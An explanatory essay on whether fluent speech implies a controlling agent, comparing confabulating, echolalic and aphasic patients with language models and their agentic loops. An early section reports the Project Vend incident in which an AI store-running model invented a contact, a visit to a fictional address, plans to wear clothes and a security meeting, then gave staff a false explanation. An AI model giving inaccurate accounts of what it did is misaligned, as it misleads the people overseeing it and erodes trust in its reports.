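# Fluent speech without a controlling agent: what neurological patients show and do not show about language models

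## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Some people with brain damage speak fluently even though the damage has impaired their understanding of words, their sense of which memories are true, their control of one hand, or the connection between the two halves of the brain. Neurologists have described such patients since the nineteenth century. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite them too, because a language model (a neural network trained to predict text, then usually trained further to act as an assistant or to carry out tasks with tools) also produces fluent language, and people disagree about what understanding or control, if any, underlies it.

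One of these patients is a man known in the philosophical literature as Henry, who has a poor memory because of damage to his frontal lobes. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on the costs and benefits of such errors, recounts his answers to questions about his family. He says correctly that he is married and has four children, but he also says that he has been married for four months, when the true figure is thirty years. Asked how he then comes to have four children, he replies, falsely, that they are adopted. Henry believes what he says, so he is not lying. He fills a gap in his memory with something that would make sense if the rest were true. Clinicians call this confabulation, which means producing a false statement or memory without intent to deceive.

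The model output comes from a small self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In spring 2025, Anthropic, an AI company, and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that newer ones have since overtaken, run the store. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that on 31 March the model, nicknamed Claudius, described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, where no such person worked. After a real employee objected, Claudius wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons, to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods. Staff pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes. Claudius's notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human,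 as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

In both exchanges, the speaker makes a false statement and, when challenged, makes a second one to explain the problem. Both speakers produce well-formed sentences that fit the conversation. Henry also has a wife, a body and thirty years of marriage that he can be wrong about. The question is what fluent language shows about the system that produces it, and in particular whether it shows that there is a controlling agent, meaning something that sets the aims that the system's words and actions serve.

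### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate rule, the decoding policy, then picks one. The rule may always take the most likely token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn. The program adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this at most a few hundred times to produce a paragraph.

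The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. For each token, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the text, so it is the same for a true statement and a false one that are predicted equally well.

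The models behind chat assistants are trained further after pretraining. Developers train them on examples of requests with good responses, and then with rewards derived from people's preferences between responses. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that it is wrong to picture this further training as a polite mask over a neutral machine, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Developers also use this training to shape the persona, the character that the model presents. In January 2026 Anthropic set out the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models in *Claude's new constitution*, and described the document as a crucial part of training.

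Developers turn an assistant into an agent, in the software sense, by putting a program around it that treats some of its output as commands, such as to search the web, send an email or change a price. The program feeds the results back into the input, and the model predicts again. According to Lin, this loop can work as a decision-making controller even though every step is still next-token prediction. It can also perform much better than a model alone. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

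Such a system "remembers" things in three places. The weights hold a compressed trace of the training text and stay fixed while the model is in use. The context window holds the current conversation and whatever else the program has put into the input. Anything else has to go into external storage, such as files, logs or user profiles, from which the program can fetch it later. Claudius had a note-keeping tool because the full history of the shop would not fit in its context window. If a made-up meeting gets into such notes, it can later look like a record of a real one.

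This way of working is now common. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that do long stretches of coding, research and financial analysis in teams where humans set the strategy. "The language model" can therefore mean the weights alone, the persona, or the whole loop with its tools and notes, and a question about controlling agents may have a different answer for each.

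### The brain, and what a dissociation proves

In almost all right-handed people, and in a majority of left-handed ones, language depends mainly on the left hemisphere of the brain. The textbook account assigns speech production to Broca's area, in the lower part of the left frontal lobe, and comprehension to Wernicke's area, in the upper part of the left temporal lobe. O'Sullivan, Brownsett and Copland (2019), in *Language and language disorders*, call this view outdated because brain imaging suggests that language relies on a network of many regions, some of them in the right hemisphere, but the names are still used as landmarks. The frontal lobes also handle much of the planning and control of action, among other things. Schnider (2003) attributes the selection of currently relevant memories to a mechanism in the anterior limbic system, a set of structures towards the front of the brain.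 The corpus callosum is the main bundle of fibres joining the hemispheres, and surgeons have cut it in some patients to treat epilepsy. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) attribute what these patients say about themselves to the left hemisphere, because it produces speech.

Aphasia is a loss of language ability, usually partial, after brain damage. In fluent aphasia, speech still flows. O'Sullivan and colleagues adopt the neurologist Marsel Mesulam's definition of aphasia as a breakdown in the two-way translation between thoughts and language. Under that definition, the patient's thoughts may be intact. Doctors can miss this, and O'Sullivan and colleagues warn against mistaking fluent aphasia for confusion.

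To tell whether the thoughts are in order, researchers usually look for a dissociation, in which a patient has lost one ability and kept another. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two people with extensive damage to the language regions. Both scored at or below chance on understanding spoken and written sentences. But both performed normally when they had to work out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another (5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7), trying each guess on a new list until they found it. They also scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a test of geometric patterns with a missing piece.

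A single dissociation may only show that one ability is harder than the other. Perhaps understanding sentences is harder than finding rules, and brain damage impairs the harder ability first. Kean and colleagues addressed this by also scanning healthy adults, and found little or no response to the logic problems in the language regions. The classical remedy is a double dissociation, in which one patient loses the first ability but keeps the second, and another patient shows the reverse. For example, some patients mainly have difficulty repeating sentences, while others repeat them well but understand them poorly. If one ability were simply harder, we would not see both patterns. A double dissociation still doesn't prove that each ability has its own brain region, and in real cases "spared" usually means relatively spared.

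Researchers have begun to apply the same reasoning to models. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of a model that names pictures, then compared its mistakes on 175 pictures with those of 88 people with aphasia. Because the model has no stage that assembles speech sounds, they predicted that its errors would resemble the patients' errors when they involved meaning ("dog" for "cat") but not when they involved sound ("mat" for "cat"). In six of eight response categories, the model's responses correlated with the patients' picture by picture, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The other two categories did not match, as predicted. The study concerns how a system selects words and does not address whether anything in the system has an aim in selecting them.

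### Three things that "controlling agent" can mean

People who argue over whether a language model has a controlling agent are often arguing about different properties.

Goal pursuit is choosing and adjusting actions so that they bring about a particular result. If a commuter finds her usual road closed and takes another one to the station, her detour is evidence that she was trying to get there. Someone can give a tourist good directions to the station without trying to get there. We can therefore test for goal pursuit by changing the circumstances and checking whether the actions change in a way that still produces the result. Goal pursuit comes in degrees, and a thermostat has a very minimal form of it. The evidence can also be mixed. Claudius was instructed to make a profit, and it reordered stock that was running low, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss. It announced a plan to abolish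 discount codes and was offering them again within days.

Unity of agency means that one set of aims governs all of a system's words and actions. For example, a woman who is saving for a house skips a holiday, cooks at home and tells her friends why, so what she says and does fits the same aim. A couple sharing an online shopping basket lacks this unity when one partner keeps adding wine and the other keeps removing it, but anyone who saw only the account would think it belonged to one indecisive person.

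Self-attribution is the ability to tell which actions are one's own and why one did them. A man who opens a window because the room is stuffy, and says so when asked, has attributed his action correctly. People using a Ouija board push the pointer and sincerely deny having pushed it. People can also be wrong about why they acted, as when a shopper takes a jam because it is at eye level and then explains the choice by praising the recipe. *Stranger than Fiction* uses the word confabulation in a broader sense that does not require a damaged memory, and so applies it to healthy people too.

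Any of these can fail while the others hold. Both partners in the couple pursue a goal and know what they are doing to the basket, but the account they share has no unity. The shopper wanted jam, got it and had no competing aim; only the explanation was wrong. A man who takes the same useless pill for his headaches every morning for a year fails at goal pursuit. All his efforts serve one aim, and he can say exactly what he is doing and why, but nothing that happens to his head changes what he does next.

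Two other things are easily confused with these three. One is language comprehension. The patients Kean and colleagues tested could barely understand a sentence, yet they proposed a rule, saw it fail and tried another, which is a small-scale form of goal pursuit. In the researchers' scans of healthy adults, this kind of rule-finding drew on a brain network distinct from the language network and active in goal-directed behaviour generally. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, people with aphasia may also continue to play chess or manage the family's finances.

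Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, from access consciousness, which Marinsek and Gazzaniga explain as the availability of information to processes such as memory, reasoning and action. Much of the public debate about language models concerns feeling. The writer Ted Chiang, whom the blog post *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes at length, argues that taking the idea of a conscious language model seriously is like taking the idea of a conscious Word document seriously. Even if he is right, a system could adjust its actions until it got a particular result without feeling anything, and it could also have feelings without pursuing any aim. Access consciousness is more closely related to self-attribution, because people can only report reasons that are available to them, but their reports can be wrong even when the information is available.

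### A weak claim and a strong claim

Writers draw two conclusions from the patients, and they are easy to run together.

The weak claim is that fluent speech alone does not prove that an agent controls what is said. One clear case of fluent speech without a controlling agent would be enough to establish it. Someone can accept the weak claim and still believe that a particular language model has goals, based on other evidence such as what it does when it meets an obstacle.

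The strong claim is that language models resemble these patients and so have no controlling agent. Establishing it requires showing that the patients lack a controlling agent in the relevant sense, and that the models resemble them in whatever determines agency, not only in how their sentences sound.

Parts of the strong claim appear separately in recent writing. *AI overconfidence mirrors human brain condition* (2025), a University of Tokyo press release, describes research that likens chatbots' convincing but incorrect answers to aphasia. The forum post *Single Stack LLMs Are Split Brain Patients*, by a self-described outsider to machine learning, instead compares language models to patients with a severed corpus callosum. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even researchers who measure the resemblance to patients disagree about how far it goes,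 and reviews studies that deliberately damaged models and reached opposite conclusions.

According to Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent*, Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, argues that human thinking is largely independent of human language, and that better modelling of language therefore gives little reason to expect intelligence. The blogger rollofthedice2 replies in *The Larger Language Mistake* that findings about the brain do not rule out thinking or understanding in language models. They disagree about intelligence, which is not the same as having aims, but their disagreement also depends on what findings about people can show about machines.

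Both claims have to be checked against each group of patients, separately for goal pursuit, unity of agency and self-attribution. Henry's answer about the adopted children, for instance, plainly gets his own past wrong, but it leaves open whether he was trying to do something when he gave it.

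## Patients who repeat and complete sentences without understanding them

Isolation of the speech area, also called mixed transcortical aphasia, is the clinical condition closest to language without a controlling agent. Brain damage spares the regions that recognise and produce speech but cuts them off from the rest of the cortex. Patients say almost nothing spontaneously and understand little or nothing, yet they can repeat other people's sentences clearly and may finish one that someone else has begun. Unlike people with Wernicke's aphasia, who talk at length without prompting, these patients are fluent only when repeating or completing what someone else says.

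### The woman who learned songs from the radio

The best-known case is a woman who had survived carbon monoxide poisoning. The neurologist Norman Geschwind published it in 1968 with Fred Quadfasel and J. M. Segarra, and Geschwind (1974) credited Quadfasel with discovering her and studying her for many years. The linguist Harry Whitaker summarised the post-mortem findings in *Brain Damage and Phonological Organization*. Most of the cortex had degenerated on both sides of the brain, but Broca's area, Wernicke's area and the arcuate fasciculus, the bundle of fibres connecting them, had survived. Some deeper structures had also lost cells, including parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex.

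She did not start conversations or answer questions, and she gave no sign of understanding what people said to her. She could still produce greetings and other stock expressions, and she repeated what she heard with normal pronunciation. If someone gave her the first line of a song or a proverb, she completed it. When someone said "Ask me no questions", she replied "I'll tell you no lies". She was completing a familiar saying, though someone who heard only that exchange might think she was wittily refusing to talk.

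She also learned songs from the radio that did not exist before her illness. This suggests that she was not only replaying phrases she had once understood and meant, and that her brain could still store a new sequence of words and produce it later, even though she showed no understanding of it. It is unclear how she did this. When an audience member asked how anyone had got her to repeat things if she could not respond to speech, Whitaker answered that she repeated things spontaneously and that the mechanism was open to speculation.

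Whitaker wrote that the woman had lost all comprehension "in the usual sense", which leaves room for some remaining understanding. Geschwind concluded from her case that comprehension is not a single ability, because she could complete common phrases and make some other distinctions while failing at others. To finish a proverb, she had to recognise which proverb it was. Geschwind had also warned in 1965 that a patient who does not obey a command may still understand it. One man could not show how to use a hammer, but when asked whether he knew how, he said "Nails". He could answer questions in single words, but the woman answered none, so difficulty with movement is unlikely to explain her whole condition.

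### Echoing and completing

Repeating another person's words is called echolalia, and patients differ in how much control they have over it. Berthier, Torres-Prioris and López-Barroso (2017), in *Thinking on Treating Echolalia in Aphasia*, distinguish several types. In ambient echolalia, the patient repeats remarks addressed to other people. In automatic echolalia, the patient repeats only remarks addressed to them, but cannot stop themselves. In mitigated echolalia, the patient changes the words or the intonation, often to gain time or to work out what the speaker meant. In a rare effortful type, the patient repeats short fragments slowly and with distorted speech.

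In *A clinical and psychological study of echo-reactions* (1947), the psychiatrist Erwin Stengel gave an example of the mitigated type. Asked when she was born, a woman with an intellectual disability repeated the question before answering it: "When I was born? 1889." Stengel also noted that in patients recovering from aphasia, automatic echoing gradually turns into this questioning kind, then disappears as comprehension returns.

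Even automatic echoing can be selective. Stengel studied a 60-year-old woman who had lost almost all understanding of speech and whose only spontaneous utterance was "te-te". She echoed Stengel when he spoke to her, but stayed silent when he turned his back and talked to himself or someone else, however loudly. When her eyes were covered, so that she could not tell whether he was addressing her, she echoed him again.

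Stengel then left sentences unfinished, and she usually finished them. He called this the completion phenomenon. After "Shake", she said "Hands". When several endings would fit, her choice depended on the circumstances. She finished "Life is" with "hard", "good" or "difficult" depending on her mood, and she named breakfast, lunch or supper depending on the time of day. When he changed the opening to "Mr. Life is", she hesitated and then said "A man". She had not been asked to complete anything and could not have understood such a request, but she looked pleased when she succeeded.

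These responses are more than recited stock phrases. Stengel thought the patient was adopting the speaker's intentions as her own and following them through, an idea he took from Freud. A simpler explanation is that she still knew how such sentences usually go, and that her mood and surroundings made one ending more available than another. His observations fit both explanations, but the simpler one does not explain why she echoed only when she was, or might have been, the person addressed.

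Deliberate mistakes in grammar tended to stop her from completing a sentence, so she was sensitive to its form as well as its familiarity. In 1976, Haiganoosh Whitaker described another patient, who reportedly corrected grammatical errors while echoing. If so, the patient was rebuilding the sentence according to the rules of the language, which can be done with very little understanding. Berthier and colleagues mention that some bilingual patients echo in their other language, so that "What time is it?" comes back as "Quelle heure est-il?" Copying sounds alone seems unable to explain this, so such a patient must retain some link between the two sentences, which probably involves their meaning.

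### Does the speech area have to be isolated?

On the classical account, which Kurt Goldstein proposed and Geschwind developed, patients with this syndrome have two areas of damage around an intact speech region. Damage towards the front of the brain prevents them from starting to speak on their own, and damage further back prevents them from connecting words with meanings. The intact region can still turn heard words into spoken ones, and the rest of the cortex can no longer restrain it.

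Some later cases fit this account. *Prominent Echolalia From Isolation of the Speech Area* describes a 58-year-old man whose stroke spared Broca's and Wernicke's areas. A month after surgery on a blocked artery, he was nearly mute but repeated sentences fluently, and he would unpredictably start parroting the examiner.

In another case, low activity in the surrounding cortex isolated the speech areas, although that cortex had not been destroyed. *Preserved repetition in thalamic afasia* (Nitrini, Lucato and colleagues, 2019) describes a 59-year-old woman examined after a haemorrhage in the left thalamus. She could repeat single words and the name of her street, and sing old songs with her caregivers. She read "close your eyes" aloud without closing them. A scan of glucose use showed very low activity across most of her left hemisphere, with better-preserved activity in the upper temporal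 lobe and, to a lesser extent, around Broca's area. Nitrini and colleagues suggest that these better-preserved areas depend less on input from the thalamus, though they caution against firm conclusions from one patient.

Other patients do not fit the classical account. López-Barroso, Paredes-Pacheco and colleagues (2023), in *Brain structural and functional correlates of the heterogenous progression*, scanned four people who had developed the syndrome after strokes. All had damage both inside and around the language regions. By the time of the scans, at least seven months after the strokes, three had recovered to milder forms of aphasia. The fourth still had the full syndrome and could repeat words and sentences almost perfectly, although the strokes had destroyed more than half of one part of Broca's area. When this patient silently repeated words in the scanner, frontal speech regions were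 active only on the right side of the brain. Because the repetition was silent, the researchers could not check that the patient was doing the task.

Berthier and colleagues report more direct evidence of the right hemisphere's role. Their patient, who had left-hemisphere damage, stopped echoing when doctors injected a short-acting anaesthetic into the artery supplying the right side. So in at least some patients, the speech comes partly or mainly from a hemisphere that was never cut off. "Isolation of the speech area" therefore describes the 1968 patient's brain well but is a misleading name for the syndrome, since a patient can have the same symptoms with much more of the brain still working together.

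### Comparison with a base model

A base model is a language model that has had pretraining but no further training. Given "Ask me no questions", it is likely to produce "I'll tell you no lies", because those words usually come next. Like the woman's reply in the 1968 case, this reply is well formed and suits the occasion, but it need not be a refusal to answer. The resemblance extends to sentences with several possible endings, since a base model could also finish "Life is" with "hard", "good" or "difficult". But the choice made by Stengel's patient depended on her own mood, and someone would have to put a mood into the prompt to get a similar effect from a model.

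The likeness between the patients and language models is weaker when we compare their other abilities. The patients' completions are short, and most are familiar phrases or predictable endings. The 1968 patient answered no questions. A base model can continue an unfamiliar story for pages. It can often answer a question that nobody has asked before if the prompt makes an answer the natural continuation, and further training makes this reliable. Models with tools can also carry out long tasks. It would be wrong to infer from the 1968 patient's case that a language model can only repeat and complete stock phrases.

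Neither the patient nor the model starts a conversation. The patient has lost the ability to begin, while a model produces text only when a program runs it. Given an empty prompt, the model will still produce text on some subject. The patient learned new songs by hearing them, but a model in use keeps a new song only while the words remain in its context window or in stored notes.

The comparison also has a problem that no list of abilities would settle. The main evidence that the patient's speech ran without control is her autopsy, which showed that the speech regions had survived but most of the surrounding cortex had not. A base model has no equivalent damage, because training did not start with a system that had aims and then disconnect them from its language. If a model has anything like aims, they developed in the same weights that produce its text, and only studies of the model's behaviour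 and internal workings could reveal them.

### Goals, unity and self-knowledge in these patients

Nothing Whitaker reports about the 1968 patient's speech suggests that she was pursuing a goal. Her words followed from what she had just heard, and there is no sign that she used them to get anything or tried a different phrase when one failed. However, Whitaker was interested in her language, and a person without usable language can still show an aim by, for example, reaching for a cup. She may well have had few aims left with so much of her cortex destroyed, but that is an inference from the damage.

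Other patients with the same diagnosis clearly had aims. The 58-year-old man tried to reply to questions but managed only faint, barely intelligible phrases. All four patients López-Barroso and colleagues studied, including the one who still had the full syndrome, had average scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning. Nitrini's patient spoke better for a few seconds when someone asked about her only son. *Echolalia from a transdiagnostic perspective* (McFayden, Kennison and Bowers, 2022) states that people with aphasia still want and intend to communicate. That seems right for these patients, but it is too general to settle whether the woman with carbon monoxide poisoning did.

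Unity of agency is hard to assess in someone who does very little, because a conflict between aims has few chances to appear. It is easier to assess in milder cases, where the patient wants to say one thing and the echo comes out anyway. *Case Report: Barely Able to Speak, Can't Stop Echoing* describes two people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative brain disease. Both could finish a sentence with a suitable word. When they had to finish it with an unrelated word, their performance collapsed because they could not suppress the expected one. One of them got round this by reading out a number instead, which raised accuracy from zero to 93 per cent but took much longer. Berthier and colleagues describe the normal restraint on echoing as a brake. In this patient the brake had failed, but the patient still had a goal and was trying to achieve it despite the automatic completion.

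Much less is known about whether patients regard the repetition as their own act. Berthier and colleagues note that patients may or may not be aware that they cannot stop echoing, and that researchers had not formally studied the question. Stengel asked one patient, the woman born in 1889, why she repeated everything he said. "Beg pardon," she replied. "I did not listen." Stengel accepted this because healthy people also repeat a question when their attention has wandered. It could equally have been a polite excuse. Either way, she treated the repetition as something she had done and could explain. Whitaker's account does not record the 1968 patient ever doing so.

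The syndrome is very rare. López-Barroso and colleagues cite four cases among 1,200 stroke patients in Lausanne, and none among 248 people with aphasia in Chile or 226 in Philadelphia. The weak claim needs only one clear case, so the syndrome's rarity doesn't count against it. The 1968 patient is a good candidate, at least for speech that repeats or completes what someone else has said. Her case is not an example of a person without aims holding a conversation or explaining something new, which is the kind of speech people have in mind when they ask whether a language model's fluency is evidence of an agent.

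## Fluent aphasia: disordered speech from people who keep their aims

Wernicke's aphasia is the best-known form of fluent aphasia. People who have it talk freely, with normal rhythm and mostly normal grammar, but they use wrong or invented words, understand other people poorly and often don't notice their mistakes. They generally still have something they want to say, and the damage affects how they put it into words. This limits the comparison that writers understandably make with a chatbot that confidently gives a wrong answer.

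### What the speech is like

A person with severe fluent aphasia might answer a question about breakfast by saying, at a normal pace, "I had my papple, and then she gave me the spoon for it, but it wasn't tarrin any more." This invented answer contains three real kinds of error. *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* gives "papple" as an example of a word that comes out with the wrong sounds. "Spoon", if the speaker means a fork, is a wrong word with a related meaning. "Tarrin" is a made-up word, which clinicians call a neologism.

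Fluent aphasic speech is not always as grammatical as it sounds. *Grammatical parallelism in aphasia revisited* (2021) examined 53 people with left-hemisphere strokes. Those who misused grammar, as fluent patients tend to, also had trouble understanding it, while those who mainly left out grammatical words did not reliably have this trouble.

*Audiovisual integration of speech in a patient with Broca's Aphasia* includes, for comparison, a Danish-speaking man known as MK who has a milder form of the condition. He says things like "Actually I feel very good" and describes a picture with "There is a tree. There is also a flagpole." He scored 45 out of 60 for naming objects, with errors such as "spoon" for "fork", and 48 out of 60 on yes-or-no questions, failing ones like "Is a dog larger than a horse?" He could follow "Point with the pen to the book" but not "Point to the book with the pen",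 because he always used the objects in the order he heard them.

Patients with more severe comprehension problems can often tell from a speaker's intonation that they are hearing a question. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, they may then give a fluent answer that has the melody of language but no meaning, and look puzzled when the clinician does not understand. Many do not realize how bad the problem is, which can hinder therapy.

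Other people can badly misjudge someone with fluent aphasia. In *Speech and Language Therapists' Views and Experiences*, an interview study about Wernicke's aphasia, therapists worried that people don't recognise the condition as a symptom of stroke. One said that when someone suddenly behaves oddly and talks incoherently, bystanders think of calling the police, and the person may end up in psychiatric detention. Hospital staff may decide that the patient is confused.

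### Why the wrong words come out, and why nobody corrects them

*From thought to language* compares Wernicke's aphasia with schizophrenia. It describes the aphasia as a failure to link words with concepts and context, not as a disorder in forming ideas. This would explain why the same person both chooses wrong words and misunderstands what other people say.

According to *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150*, Carl Wernicke, the neurologist who described the condition in 1874, thought that a stored memory of how a word sounds corrects our choice of mouth movements when we say it. In his view, damage to these memories leaves the movements uncorrected, so the person says the wrong thing.

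A later theory, the perceptual loop hypothesis, concerns errors that people have already spoken aloud. It holds that speakers monitor their own speech with the same comprehension that they use for other people's. The review *Metacognitive Treatment in Acquired Brain Injury and Its Applicability to Aphasia* uses it to explain poor awareness of errors in fluent aphasia, since people cannot correct an error that they do not understand when they hear it. MK's case seems to fit, because he understood most questions and could tell when a word would not come, but it is a weak test because a missing word is easier to notice than a wrong one.

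The damage usually includes the back of the left superior temporal gyrus, a ridge along the top of the temporal lobe, and may extend into neighbouring temporal and parietal regions. The exact site is less certain than textbook diagrams suggest. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the idea of Wernicke's area came from a single patient, a 75-year-old woman who understood so little that some people thought she was deaf. Wernicke later added another patient. Most patients do not fit neatly into one type of aphasia. The symptoms occur together partly because one branch of an artery supplies much of the left temporal lobe, so a blockage there can damage several functions at once.

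### What people with Wernicke's aphasia keep

When MK could not find a spoken word, he sometimes wrote it down correctly and read it aloud. At other times he used an English word in place of the Danish one. Like the commuter who took a detour, he was trying to do something in particular, in his case to say something, and he changed his method when the usual one failed.

Patients also keep some ordinary habits of conversation. Someone who answers a question with jargon has still recognised that it is their turn to speak, and someone who looks puzzled at a listener's blank face presumably expected to be understood. Menn and co-authors (1998) found that Japanese and English speakers with aphasia could still use language appropriately in a situation (pragmatic competence), although their grammar was impaired. Therapists in the interview study said that most people with Wernicke's aphasia have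 mild or no physical impairments, so they can still do many everyday activities.

It is much less clear that they keep their ability to reason. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, gave 81 people with left-hemisphere strokes the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, people match cards showing different items in different colours without being told the matching rule. The examiner says only whether each match is correct, and changes the rule from time to time without warning. The 35 people without aphasia worked out an average of 4.4 of the six rules, and the 46 with aphasia worked out 2.6. All five people with Wernicke's aphasia worked out one rule or none, as did two with transcortical sensory aphasia, in which people also understand poorly but can still repeat what they hear.

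This test closely matches the definition of goal pursuit, because it measures whether people change what they do when their approach stops working. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that Wernicke's aphasia impairs only language. But it does not show that the patients had stopped trying. All but one of the Wernicke's patients found at least one rule, so they could use the examiner's feedback at first. After that, they could not work out what the examiner wanted.

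Another of Baldo's comparisons is less convincing. Sixty stroke patients put pictures in order to tell a story, which requires reasoning, and looked for missing parts in drawings, which requires less. After adjustment for age, education, lesion size and time since the stroke, the patients with aphasia did significantly worse than those without it only on the story task. But compared with healthy people of the same age, 13.5 per cent of the patients with aphasia were seriously impaired on the story task and 18.9 per cent on the missing parts. If aphasia mainly harmed reasoning, we would expect more of them to be impaired on the story task.

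### Thinking with almost no language

Some people lose far more language than MK did and still reason well. People with global aphasia can barely produce or understand language. Fedorenko and Varley (2016) report in *Language and thought are not the same thing* that people with this condition can add and subtract, solve logic problems, think about another person's thoughts, enjoy music and find their way around.

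The arithmetic evidence comes from *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005), which tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had lost much of the left hemisphere's language regions to strokes or infections. None of them could reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". The researchers therefore gave them sums in which order also matters, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. The men could solve these, and they solved most of a set of problems with brackets, where working from left to right gives the wrong answer. They were allowed pen and paper, but not a calculator.

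*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) tested S.A. and P.R. with drawings instead of numbers. The men saw, for example, a police officer arresting a criminal or a criminal arresting a police officer, and judged whether the event was plausible. Both drawings contain the same people, so the men had to work out who was doing what to whom. They then saw the drawings again with written sentences and judged whether each sentence matched.

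Kean and colleagues tested S.A. again, along with another man, G.S., on the number-list rules described earlier. G.S. sometimes drew a diagram of the rule he had found. Both men scored well above the average for their age on the geometric patterns.

| Study | Task | Patients' scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varley and colleagues | Matching spoken sentences to pictures | S.A. 49, S.O. 32, P.R. 38 out of 100 | Guessing gives 50 |
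| Varley and colleagues | Subtraction where order matters | S.A. 40, S.O. 35, P.R. 37 out of 40 | No control group |
| Ivanova and colleagues | Matching written sentences to drawings | S.A. 60.8%, P.R. 46.4% | Controls 98.3% |
| Ivanova and colleagues | Judging whether a drawn event is plausible | S.A. 91.0%, P.R. 84.6% | Controls 95.7% |
| Kean and colleagues | Finding rules for number lists | S.A. 19 out of 25, G.S. 39 out of 40 | No significant difference from controls |

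Ivanova and colleagues also scanned 24 healthy adults and analysed the scans of 21. The language regions responded when these adults judged the drawings. The patients had lost most of these regions in the left hemisphere but could still do the task. So a region can be active during a kind of thinking that doesn't depend on it.

Other studies examine reasoning about beliefs and causes. In a false-belief task, the patient has to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do, such as where they will look for an object that has been moved. In a second-order task, the patient has to work out what one person thinks another believes. Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning*, found that patient PH was almost perfect on both, despite a severe loss of grammar. Kean and colleagues also cite an earlier patient with severely impaired grammar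 who could reason about causes.

### How clean is the split between language and thought?

These studies involve very few people, and S.A. took part in three of them, at ages 57, 68 and 78. Kean and colleagues defend the small numbers by arguing that such severe language loss is rare, and that patients with milder loss might reason with whatever language they have left.

Baldo and colleagues think that even the severe patients have too much language left to show that reasoning doesn't need it. S.A. understood almost no grammar, but he matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures. The worst performers in Baldo's study also had trouble with word meanings. On this view, S.A. can reason because he can still use words silently in his head, which people with severe Wernicke's aphasia cannot do. Baldo and colleagues cite Jill Bolte Taylor, a neuroanatomist who described a silence inside her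 head after a left-hemisphere stroke and found it harder to think problems through. They also note that healthy people do worse on some reasoning tasks while repeating irrelevant speech.

Kean and colleagues reply that language regions lie close to regions for other kinds of thinking, so one stroke can damage both. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the damage, but two strokes of the same size can destroy different areas of the brain. Kean and colleagues also object that many of the repetition experiments lack an equally difficult non-verbal distraction, so the extra effort may cause the impairment.

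Patients can do well on one kind of reasoning task and badly on another. According to Baldo and colleagues, PH passed the belief tasks but did very badly on card sorting. They also mention a patient with fluent aphasia who passed belief tasks but had trouble putting pictures in order. Results on numerical tasks are also mixed. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, studied 104 stroke survivors. People with more severe aphasia tended to be worse at exact arithmetic, and the damage linked to the two problems overlapped considerably. The ability to judge which of two clouds of dots was larger was not significantly related to aphasia. However, part of the exact-arithmetic score came from recognising or writing down spoken numbers, which would be hard for anyone with poor comprehension.

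The patients with preserved reasoning show that adults can do a good deal of reasoning without usable grammar. It is still unknown whether they could do so without word meanings. These cases also don't show that language is unnecessary for learning to reason, since all of these people learned to speak normally before their brain damage.

A woman known as Chelsea was born deaf and had almost no access to language until she got hearing aids at 32. Baldo and colleagues report that she later solved every visual-completion item on a pattern test but only 20 per cent of those that required relational reasoning. Her lack of schooling may have contributed to the low score. Yet her family said that, before she had any language, she did household chores and looked after younger siblings. She did not need language to have aims and act on them, even if it helps with abstract reasoning.

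### Why the comparison with chatbots runs the wrong way

The comparison in the University of Tokyo press release has some basis, since both a chatbot and a person with Wernicke's aphasia can fluently say something wrong and fail to notice. But their errors are usually of different kinds. When a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle, the words are suitable but the statement is false, whereas a patient who asks for a spoon when he wants a fork knows what he wants but uses the wrong word.

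Language models also assign low probability to aphasic speech. In *Clinical efficacy of pre-trained large language models through the lens of aphasia*, Cong, LaCroix and Lee (2024) scored sentences with GPT-2, an early language model, by averaging −log *p* over the words, so higher scores mean less probable text. A healthy speaker's sentence, "And they get married and live happily ever after", scored 3.04, while "Okay let's something there to get everybody around it", from a speaker with aphasia, scored 6.26. A model that wrote the way many of these patients talk would be bad at predicting ordinary text.

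Current models produce coherent text and can follow long instructions. Kean and colleagues note that language models have reached human-level performance on a range of language tasks. Clinicians judge patients' comprehension by what they can do with a sentence, and by that standard these models understand far better than a person with severe Wernicke's aphasia.

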